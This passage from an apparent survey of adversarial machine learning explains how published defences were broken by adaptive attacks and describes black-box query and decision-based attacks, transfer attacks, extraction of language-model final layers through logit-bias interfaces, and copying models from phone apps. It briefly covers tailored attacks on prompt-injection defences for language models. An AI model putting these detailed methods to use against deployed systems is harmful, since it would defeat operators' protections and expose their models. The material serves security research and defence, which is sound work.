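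Thermometer encoding is a function with jumps. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the model forwards with the real encoding but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. The gradients were slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation.

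To attack defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws at each step, a method known as expectation over transformation. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image. Averaging over a sample of the random choices was enough to defeat it, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of the choices as "computationally impossible".

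| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar changes | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

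The designers of the patch-based defence told Athalye and colleagues that it might work better against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt images. That may be true, but a defender would then be relying on those details staying secret, which Kerckhoffs' principle advises against.

### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

Adaptive testing then became normal practice, but it still failed to catch weak defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only well-known techniques. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues found that they had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

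One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and each gradient is accurate only for very small changes. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, where the designers had used at most 40, and it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly altered copies. An attack using these estimates reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

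Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and watching how the class scores changed. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. It relied on standard attacks producing images that tend to be either very close to the boundary between two classes, where noise can change the label, or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to make the adversarial example's scores match that image's scores. The resulting examples always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

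The two attacks have little in common, and neither would have worked against all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each one depends on understanding a particular defence.

The problem has since spread to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that attacks tailored to each defence got past most of the defences it tested, including some that had looked strong in their original evaluations. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. It notes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that are not tailored to the defence, and it tests Gemini's defences with adaptive attacks to avoid "security through obscurity".

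### How well the best image classifiers resist

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. In May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model in its public collection was one from 2024. It classified 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% when the attacks could change each colour value by up to ε = 8/255, or about 3% of its range. A white-box attacker could therefore still fool it on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. A model with ordinary training scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack.

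Defences have improved slowly. The best figure in late 2020 was 65.87%, according to an early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. It listed Mądry and colleagues' method at 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported, and four other published defences at below 1.5%.

AutoAttack combines white-box and black-box attacks. *RobustBench* reports that almost all the accuracy figures it checked from original papers fell when the models were tested with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is stronger than a basic PGD attack. In a demonstration on 50 images, one model kept 58% accuracy under basic PGD and 52% under a reduced version of AutoAttack that used two of its four parts.

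Using a fixed set of attacks seems to conflict with Tramèr and colleagues' view that every defence needs attacks designed for it. Croce and colleagues deal with this by accepting only models that generally have non-zero gradients, do not behave randomly, and do not run an optimisation loop when they classify an image. These rules exclude most of the tricks that had made weak defences look strong. Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks on the models they list, and use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

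### Who has full knowledge in practice?

If a developer publishes a model's architecture and weights, an attacker can download the model, compute gradients on their own hardware and test as many adversarial examples as they like before they interact with the deployed system. Query limits don't slow this preparation, and the operator's logs don't record it.

Attackers can now download the weights of fairly recent models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a company builds a product on an open-weight model and changes only some of the weights, attackers can download most of the product's model.

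An attacker who has only downloaded the weights may still not know the defences around the deployed system. An insider can come closer to full knowledge, because an engineer who works on a model may have ordinary access to its weights, its training data and the code of its defences. A thief gets only what was in the files they copied. Developers who ship models to phones and other devices also give every user a copy, although they may encrypt it.

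### Is white-box testing realistic?

Many researchers doubt that white-box attacks are realistic. Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that research on gradient attacks has drifted away from what attackers do in practice. The phishing attackers in the first section, for example, cropped and blurred images. Few respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey reported the access that white-box evasion needs.

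In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) test their own defence against white-box attacks but write that adversaries cannot get such access in the real world, so the setting is better suited to research. That claim is too strong in general, because many models have public weights. It is more plausible for a closed model on a well-guarded server.

Supporters of white-box testing reply that it estimates the worst case and does not rely on secrecy. This matters because a defender rarely knows what an attacker has learned, and secrets can leak once the model is in use.

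An attacker with full knowledge can do much more damage than a weaker one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under seven steps of white-box PGD, but 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from an independently trained copy. It kept 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, when they came from a copy without adversarial training. A company that spent heavily to improve white-box accuracy might get little protection against the attackers it actually faces.

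Athalye and colleagues accept that some parts of a system may stay secret, but say that a convincing threat model should at least give the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to make queries. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

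The reply to Apruzzese and colleagues also covers only the worst case within a particular budget. Someone who blurs a logo may change many pixels by far more than 8/255, and RobustBench's main ranking doesn't measure such attacks. Croce and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a model with ordinary training was 74.4% accurate, while one trained to resist small pixel changes was only 31.1% accurate. Adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of image corruption they test, but resistance to gradient attacks is a poor guide to accuracy on some of them.

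### When a failed attack proves little

Another weakness of white-box tests is that they estimate the worst case only if the attack is good. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A model that keeps 80% of its accuracy in a white-box test may be robust, or the tester may have used too few steps, a poor loss function or a gradient that the defence had made useless.

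A black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one, so when it does, that is one sign that the white-box attack was too weak. A model that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% under their black-box attack, which used adversarial examples generated on another model. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30% with a better white-box attack.

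An attack with a large enough budget should also succeed every time. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose designers had tested it on handwritten digits with ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. The designers' attacks still failed to bring the accuracy down to zero, which was evidence that the attacks were weak. Results are equally suspicious when one step works better than many, when random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, or when a larger budget brings no more success.

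Meymani and Razavi-Far apply one of these checks to their defence. Its accuracy falls steadily as the attacks get stronger, and they argue that this shows it does not hide its gradients. That is a good sign, but a defence can show none of the obvious warning signs and still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published tests of the noise-based detector, but they then reduced its detection rate from 71.4% to zero.

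## What can an attacker do with inputs and outputs alone?

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can estimate its gradient by testing small changes to the input, rather than calculating it from the weights. For example, if a small change to a photograph of a cat lowers the model's score for "cat", that change helps the attacker make the model misclassify the photograph. With enough of these tests, the attacker can do without the weights. For some models, the attacker can even work out the weights from the outputs and so gain white-box access.

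### Measuring the gradient from scores

When a service returns scores, an attacker can alter the input to lower a number computed from them. A common choice is the margin, which *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines as the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If a classifier gives a picture of a cat 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, the margin is 0.5, and the predicted label changes when the margin falls below 0.

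Let f(x) be the margin for the image x. The attacker can estimate how it responds to input i with two queries:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change of 1 in input i and no change elsewhere, and h is a small number. This is the finite-difference formula. *ZOO* (2017) is named after zeroth-order optimisation, which optimises a function using only its values. The paper used the formula with h = 0.0001. If raising a pixel by that amount gives a margin of 0.50002 and lowering it gives 0.49998, the estimated slope is 0.00004/0.0002 = 0.2.

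Inception-v3, a classifier for photographs in the ImageNet collection, takes 268,203 input values per image. At two queries per value, one full gradient requires 536,406 queries, and forty steps of PGD would require more than 21 million.

*ZOO* avoids most of this work by updating the image after measuring only 128 input values. It also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) and enlarges it to cover the photograph. In tests on 150 photographs, this attack fooled Inception-v3 88.9% of the time, using at most about 384,000 queries per photograph. A white-box attack succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large.

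Those were untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a label the attacker chose. In a deliberately difficult test, *ZOO* needed about 3.9 million queries before Inception-v3 first labelled a bagel as a grand piano.

A real interface can also spoil the measurement. On an 8-bit image, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level, so a service that accepts only such images would round it away. The attacker would have to use a larger h, which gives a cruder estimate.

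### Testing many inputs at once

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made each query test the whole image. Their method, natural evolution strategies, adds a pattern of random noise u to the image, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two scores:

g ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ

The sum runs over n patterns, and σ sets the strength of the noise. If adding a pattern gives a higher score than subtracting it, the pattern points partly in the direction that increases the score, so the average weights it in proportion to the difference.

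The three-input classifier from the first section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), shows how this saves queries. To keep the numbers simple, let the noise be +1 or −1 for each input. The pattern (1, 1, −1) changes the score at a rate of 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it contributes (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The pattern (1, −1, 1) has a rate of 3.5 and contributes (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). Their average is (2, −1.5, 1.5). The second and third values are the wrong size, but all three signs are right after four queries, whereas the finite-difference formula needs six. This is partly luck, because the second sign would have been wrong with the patterns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1).

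The saving in queries is much larger on photographs. PGD computes a new direction at every step, so it can work with rough gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient with finite differences.

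Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up on estimating gradients and used random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, shift the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
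4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels wide to about 3 on an image of 224 by 224.

Every version of the image uses almost the whole budget, so the attacker doesn't waste queries on small changes. The squares matter because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, process small patches of neighbouring pixels together. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels independently, the attack on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 using squares. The closest competing attack, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits*, took 129.

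On a third classifier, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

Because random search ignores gradients, it also works on models whose gradients mislead an attacker. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist small changes to each pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with a limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead. At a distance of 2.0, white-box PGD with 100 restarts reduced the classifier's accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 16.7%.

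### Walking along the boundary

If the service returns only a label, the attacker learns almost nothing from small changes to an image, because they rarely change the label. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an image that already gets a wrong label, such as the original with heavy noise added, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The attacker learns the most at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label.

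Boundary Attack (Brendel et al., 2018) does this by trial and error. It tries a random move that brings the image closer to the original, keeps the move if the label is still wrong, and discards it otherwise. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) pointed out in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that the discarded moves also contain information, because they show where the boundary is.

Their own attack repeats three operations. A binary search between the current image and the original finds a point on the boundary. The attacker then sends the model B slightly altered copies of that point and combines the answers:

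v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Each u_b is a random direction, δ is a very small distance, and φ is +1 if the copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one. Directions that lead to a wrong label are added to the average and those that lead to the right label are subtracted. Movements along the boundary mostly cancel, so the average points roughly along the gradient. The attacker then takes a step in that direction, halving the step if the label changes back, and searches for the boundary again. B is 100 in the first round and grows later, when the attacker needs more precision.

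After 1,000 queries per image, about 70% of the adversarial examples that Chen and colleagues' attack made against a CIFAR-10 classifier were within 8/255 of the original at every pixel. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. A defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote made labels near the decision boundary unreliable, so the new attack's binary search could not converge until Chen and colleagues made it less precise.

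Ilyas and colleagues found another way to attack a service that returns only labels, which is to estimate the scores. The attacker makes many noisy copies of the current image and counts how often the target label appears. If 30 of 100 copies get the label, the attacker treats 0.3 as the image's score. The attacker can then estimate a gradient from such scores, but each score takes many queries.

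### What the interface returns

The table compares attacks on ImageNet classifiers at the same perturbation limit, ε = 0.05. Chen and colleagues report median distances rather than success rates at this limit, so their rows show only whether more or fewer than half of the attacks would have stayed within the limit.

| Output | Attack | Goal | Target | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
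| All scores | Square Attack | Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 11 (median) | 100% |
| Label only | HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Under half |
| Label only | HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 5,000 | Over half |
| Label only | HopSkipJump | Chosen label | ResNet-50 | 20,000 | Under half |
| All scores | Ilyas and colleagues | Chosen label | Inception-v3 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
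| Top score and label | Ilyas and colleagues | Chosen label | Inception-v3 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Label only | Ilyas and colleagues | Chosen label | Inception-v3 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |

The last three rows are the most directly comparable because they share the same classifier and goal. Compared with an attack that could see every score, an attack that could see only the top score needed about four times as many queries, and one that could see only the label needed more than 200 times as many. These ratios depend on the attacks that existed in 2018, and a better label-only attack would lower the second ratio.

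The number of queries an attack needs depends as much on the attacker's goal as on the output the model returns. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure is plausible for untargeted attacks that use the model's scores, but far too low for the targeted attacks in the table.

When a service shows only the top few classes, an attacker aiming for a particular class probably won't find it on the list, so they cannot see whether its score is rising. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a picture of the target class and gradually blending in the original image, while keeping the target class on the list. They used this method against Google's commercial image service, which returned at most ten labels per image, with scores that were not probabilities. The service had thousands of possible labels and did not publish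 a list of them.

Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query-based attacks and found that newer architectures such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted them better than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. The query counts in the table may therefore be too low for a more recent classifier. They also found that images far from the decision boundary needed more queries, so query counts vary considerably around the median.

### Borrowing gradients from a surrogate

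Some attackers cannot query the target at all and have to rely on adversarial examples made on a surrogate model. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who cannot test against the victim's detector before attacking.

An attacker who can make some queries can use them to build a better surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) describes how. The attacker asks the target to label a small set of images and trains a surrogate on those labels. The surrogate's gradients show which changes to the images would alter its output most, so the attacker makes those changes, has the target label the new images, and trains the surrogate again on the larger set. Each round doubles the number of images and adds new ones where it matters most that the surrogate match the target.

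*ZOO* compared this method, starting from 150 images and running five rounds, with direct queries on a handwritten-digit classifier. FGSM examples made on the surrogate fooled the target in 40.6% of untargeted attacks and 7.5% of targeted ones, while measuring the gradient on the target succeeded in 100% and 98.9%. And the surrogate had the advantage of sharing the target's architecture, which an outsider might not be able to match. But once the surrogate existed, each adversarial example took 0.002 seconds and no queries, compared with more than a minute for the direct attack. An attacker who needs only one success in many attempts might therefore prefer the surrogate.

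The choice of surrogate strongly affects how well an attack transfers to the target. Zheng and colleagues found that examples transfer better between models that were trained in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that traces transfer to how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Attackers can also use several surrogates at once, on the theory that a change that fools all of them exploits something the target shares with them. They also commonly shift or resize the image at each step, so that the attack does not depend on quirks of one surrogate.

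Transfer attacks have worked against commercial products. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model and using what they learned from it.

Defenders can prepare for transfer attacks by training on adversarial examples from several other models. Chen and colleagues mention this as a reason to prefer querying the target directly, which lets the attacker adapt to whatever the target has learned.

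Many attackers would do best to combine transfer and query-based attacks. They can start a query-based attack from an example that almost transfers, or use the surrogate's gradient to choose which directions to test. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks that used a surrogate needed fewer queries and smaller changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that such comparisons leave out the computation needed to train the surrogate, which is considerable for ImageNet. This objection is weaker when an attacker can download a suitable model for free.

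### Turning outputs into weights

An attacker can recover a linear model's weights just by solving a few equations, as the first section showed. Deep networks mix their weights in a way that no simple set of equations can undo, but many are built from units that have a detectable effect on the output.

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. If the attacker moves the input in a straight line, the output of a ReLU network follows a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b − 1 from the inputs a and b, and the rest of the network multiplies the unit's output by 3. Where 2a − b passes 1, the slope of the output jumps by 6 for a and by −3 for b. The other units have the same slope on both sides of the bend, so the jumps come from this unit alone. The ratio of the jumps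 gives the ratio of the unit's weights, 2 to −1, and the position of the bend gives the constant.

The attacker doesn't learn the factor of 3 from this bend, but can account for it when solving the next layer. The missing sign is a bigger problem. A unit computing −2a + b + 1 would produce the same bend, so the attacker still has to find out on which side the unit is active. Side-channel measurements can help with this kind of extraction, as described in the section on power use.

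Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They solved one layer, removed its effect and moved on to the next. With about 3 million queries, they recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, and the copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues used nearly as many queries to fool a classifier on a single image. The extracted network was much smaller than an ImageNet classifier, but an attacker with the copy could attack any number of images without querying the original again.

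The method needs very precise numbers. To measure a slope on one side of a bend, the attacker has to take steps too short to reach the next bend. If a step is 0.000001 long and the slope is 6, the output changes by 0.000006, which a service that reports four decimal places would never show. A service that accepts only 8-bit images would block such short steps. Errors in one layer carry over into the next, so imprecision does more damage in deeper networks.

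This method does not work on large language models, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness in them. A language model scores every token, or piece of text, that might come next. Its final layer computes these scores by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a large table of weights. The vocabulary has many more than h tokens, so the scores cannot vary freely. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five scores would be a mixture of the same two lists. An attacker who collected three lists would find that the third was a mixture of the other two, and so learn that h was 2. The two lists would also reveal the table of weights, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

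The interfaces showed only the top few scores, but some also let customers add a bonus to chosen tokens. An attacker could give different tokens a large bonus in each query to bring them into the visible list, then subtract the bonus. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models for under $20, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

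OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after hearing of the attack. One remedy the paper discusses is to stop customers from using score bonuses and visible scores together, since the attack depended on the combination. The attack exposed only the last of the model's many layers, and nobody can compute a gradient back to the input from that layer alone. The attackers had moved from black-box to gray-box access but were still far from white-box access.

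### Query limits, prices and detection

Queries cost money and take time. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their median targeted attack would cost about $22 with all scores, $113 with the top score and $6,500 with labels only. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote. At that rate, the three attacks would take about 6 minutes, 28 minutes and 25 hours.

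A query limit that deters someone from fooling an image filter once may not deter a competitor from copying a valuable model. Attackers can also use their queries to build a surrogate model and reuse it, which reduces the number of queries per attack. Query limits therefore protect best against attackers who need a new search for every input and gain little from each success.

Operators can also look for suspicious queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. Their own attack would be easy to detect this way, since it sends at least 100 nearly identical images in every round. Square Attack is harder to detect on a weak target, because it may succeed after a dozen queries. A transfer attack without queries sends the operator nothing before the adversarial example itself.

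Attackers can respond by slowing down, mixing in unrelated images or spreading the queries over several accounts. A detector that compares queries only within one account would miss the last tactic, while one that compares across all accounts has to store and search a record of every customer's images. Honest customers also send similar images, such as consecutive camera frames, so a strict detector would block some of them.

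Each way of saving queries has a drawback for the attacker. Using more accounts costs money, attacking more slowly delays the result, and building a surrogate model takes data and computation. Returning less detailed outputs makes most attacks take more resources, but it also removes confidence scores that some customers use, for example to send uncertain cases to a person.

All of these controls depend on queries passing through a server the operator runs, which doesn't happen when the model is on the attacker's own device.

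## What does a hacked device reveal when it holds a whole model?

An attacker who owns a phone may be able to copy its models as well as query them. Developers accept this risk because local models have large advantages. As Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, private data can stay on the phone, the app works offline, and the developer needs fewer servers. Speed matters most in vehicles, which have to recognise a pedestrian without waiting for a data centre to reply. A security camera with its own model doesn't have to upload video all day.

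The large studies of how well developers protect these models cover Android apps, which researchers can download in bulk. Their figures may not apply to cameras and cars.

### What each level of access exposes

| Where the model is | Who can read it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Application package | Anyone who can download the app | The model file, sometimes in encrypted form |
| The phone's storage | Someone who has got past the barriers between apps | Also any model the app fetched after installation |
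| Memory, while the app runs | Someone who controls the app or the operating system | The decrypted model, its inputs and its intermediate results |

The application package is the file a phone downloads to install an app. An attacker can unpack it on an ordinary computer, so reading a model from it doesn't require breaking into a phone.

Encryption makes the model file unreadable in the package and in storage. It helps much less once the app runs, because the app normally has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Sun and colleagues found plaintext copies in memory of models that developers had encrypted several times. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, note that some apps even ship the decryption key in the same package as the model. A trusted execution environment can keep the decrypted model out of the attacker's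 reach, but few of the protections in use rely on one.

An attacker who only wants the model can do all of this on their own phone, which runs the same app as everyone else's. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* that reading the memory of a stranger's phone is harder. Doing so also exposes the photos, speech or text that the stranger gives the model.

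### How many apps protect their models?

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these apps, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models. Some developers had scrambled the names inside a model to make it harder to understand, but Sun and colleagues still counted those models as unprotected because an attacker can run them.

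They then ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searched its memory, which exposed the models in 66% of cases. Later papers, including *NeuroDeX* (2025), repeat this figure as if it covered every app with a protected model, but according to Sun and colleagues' slides, it covers only the apps they analysed. A firmer result is that they extracted 18 different models, which appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of all apps with protected models.

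Nayan and colleagues repeated the package test on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 models, roughly 3,000 of them unique. Sun and colleagues' tool could read 48.8% of all the models and 33.8% of the unique ones. The readable share rose over the period, despite wider awareness of the problem. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, reports that the study extracted all 16,500 models, but that is the number it found.

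These figures imply that each readable model appeared in about eight copies on average, compared with about four for the others. One likely reason is that many readable models are standard components. Of the 1,345 models that Huang and Chen (2022) collected from Android apps for *Smart App Attack*, 1,120 were unmodified parts of a Google toolkit for detecting faces, barcodes and text. Copying one of these reveals no trade secret, but an attacker can still use the copy to prepare adversarial examples.

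Extraction from memory was much less successful in the newer study. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models and recovered none that was complete and usable. Some apps blocked the analysis tool or never started the model, and others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. The result is a reason to doubt that the 66% figure still holds, but it is weak evidence that the models are safe, because a criminal with the right bank account would get past one of the main obstacles.

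*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files that Apple ships with its operating systems on six platforms. It found that the weights were in plaintext and that the software did not check at run time whether anyone had altered them.

### From a copied file to a gradient

An attacker who copies a model may not get gradients straight away. TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a widely used format for phone models, is inference-only, so its software can run a model forwards but cannot work backwards through the layers to compute gradients. Huang and Chen therefore called their attack gray-box, even though the attacker can read every weight.

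Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tested how much of a barrier this is. They extracted 244 TFLite models from Android apps and tried to convert them to PyTorch, a framework that does compute gradients. Existing tools converted only 16.

Part of the difficulty is quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers. The file also holds a scale and a zero point for turning them back into ordinary numbers:

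weight = (stored integer − zero point) × scale

With a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.02, a stored 178 stands for a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that does this arithmetic in advance and replaces phone-specific operations with combinations of basic ones. A quantized model rounds its intermediate results. The replacement formula scales and limits them but leaves out the rounding, which, like the thermometer encoding described earlier, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

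The program converted 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%. The other 18 used custom or outdated operations that it couldn't match closely enough. In tests on nine image classifiers, the converted models' accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the originals'. Attacks using gradients from the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks that used similar models as surrogates, and the changes to the image were a hundred times smaller.

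Missing gradients are therefore mostly an engineering problem. When conversion fails, the attacker can still run the model locally and use the score-based attacks from the previous section, with no fees or query limit.

Compilation is a bigger obstacle. Some developers turn the model into machine code, so there is no model file to copy, and the compiler may merge several layers into one. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* calls this a significant challenge for attackers, but *NeuroDeX* and other projects are developing tools to reconstruct models from the compiled code.

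An attacker also has to know what the model's inputs and outputs mean. The app may crop a photograph and rescale its colours before passing it to the model, and an attack that ignores these steps may fail. The app contains the code for these steps, and a tool called DeMistify reuses it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that the tool succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 82.7%.

### One device, many targets

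Phones running the same version of an app usually hold the same weights. If an altered image fools the model on the attacker's phone, it should fool the model on the other phones too. The attacker does the hard work once and never has to break into the other phones. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and contrasts such attacks with ones that change a model's weights in memory, which require access to each device.

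The same attack can work on several apps, because developers often license models from the same supplier. Nayan and colleagues cite a model that more than 80 apps shared. A model that ships with an operating system may reach even more people.

Real fleets are less uniform than this suggests. Hao and colleagues cite Facebook's estimate that its AI models ran on more than 2,000 chip designs in tens of thousands of types of phone and tablet. A developer may adapt a model into thousands of versions for such a fleet, and some devices will be running old ones. An attack prepared on one version then has to transfer to the others.

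A physical attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, must also work on cameras that see it from different angles and in different light. Attackers can prepare for this by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, the method Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences. Hao and colleagues' results support the case for fleet-wide reuse, but they ran their experiments on a server and did not test a real fleet.

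### When the device holds a compressed copy

A company may train a large model on its servers and ship only a compressed copy to devices. The copy's weights differ slightly from the original's, so an attack that fools the copy may fail against the original. Because the company uses the original for testing, it may miss such an attack.

The three-input classifier from the first section shows both effects. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5). If the compressed copy can store only multiples of 0.6, its weights become (1.8, −1.2, 0.6). The signs haven't changed, so the best attack on the copy is also the best attack on the original. For the input (1, 1, 1), the copy's score is 1.2 and the original's is 1.5. With ε = 0.4, the copy's score falls to −0.24 and its label flips, but the original's score falls only to 0.1 and its label stays positive. With ε = 0.45, both labels flip.

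Hao and colleagues compared three ImageNet classifiers with 8-bit copies of them. The copies were only 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, but on 6.3% to 8.1% of images, either the copy or its original was right and the other was wrong. The accuracy gap is smaller because the images that only the copy got right partly offset those that only the original got right.

Their attack, DIVA, looks for images on which the two models disagree. It uses PGD to increase this quantity:

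P_original(true class) − c · P_copy(true class)

Each P is the probability a model gives to the correct label, and c sets how much the attack focuses on fooling the copy. Hao and colleagues used c = 1, a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, on 3,000 images that the models classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it fooled the copy but not the original.

| What the attacker holds | Attack | Fooled only the copy |
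|---|---|---|
| Both models | DIVA | 92.3–97% |
| The compressed copy | DIVA with a surrogate for the original | 71.1–96.2% |
| Neither model | DIVA with surrogates for both | 30.3–77.2% |
| The compressed copy | Ordinary PGD | 30.2–50.9% |

The second row probably overstates how well an attacker would do against a proprietary model. Hao and colleagues made the originals by fine-tuning public ImageNet models, and where possible they started the surrogates from public ImageNet weights too. An attacker wouldn't have this head start if the company had trained its model from scratch.

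The last row also shows that an attack on the copy often works against the original. Ordinary PGD fooled the 8-bit copy of ResNet-50 on 98.7% of images. It fooled only the copy on 40.8% of images, so it fooled both models on about 58%. An attacker who takes a compressed model off a phone therefore has a good surrogate for the version on the server, even without trying to make the attack transfer.

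Adversarial training made the hidden attack much harder. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, DIVA fooled the copy without fooling the original in 12.8% of cases, and PGD did so in 10.5%. The copy was still vulnerable, with an accuracy of only about 22% under either attack.

A company could catch attacks like DIVA by testing suspicious inputs on the versions it has shipped as well as on the original. With thousands of versions in use, that would take a lot of computation.

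### When the device holds a fine-tuned public model

Developers often build a phone model by taking a public one and retraining its last layers for their own task. Huang and Chen give an example, based on a TensorFlow tutorial, in which 154 of the model's 156 layers stay unchanged.

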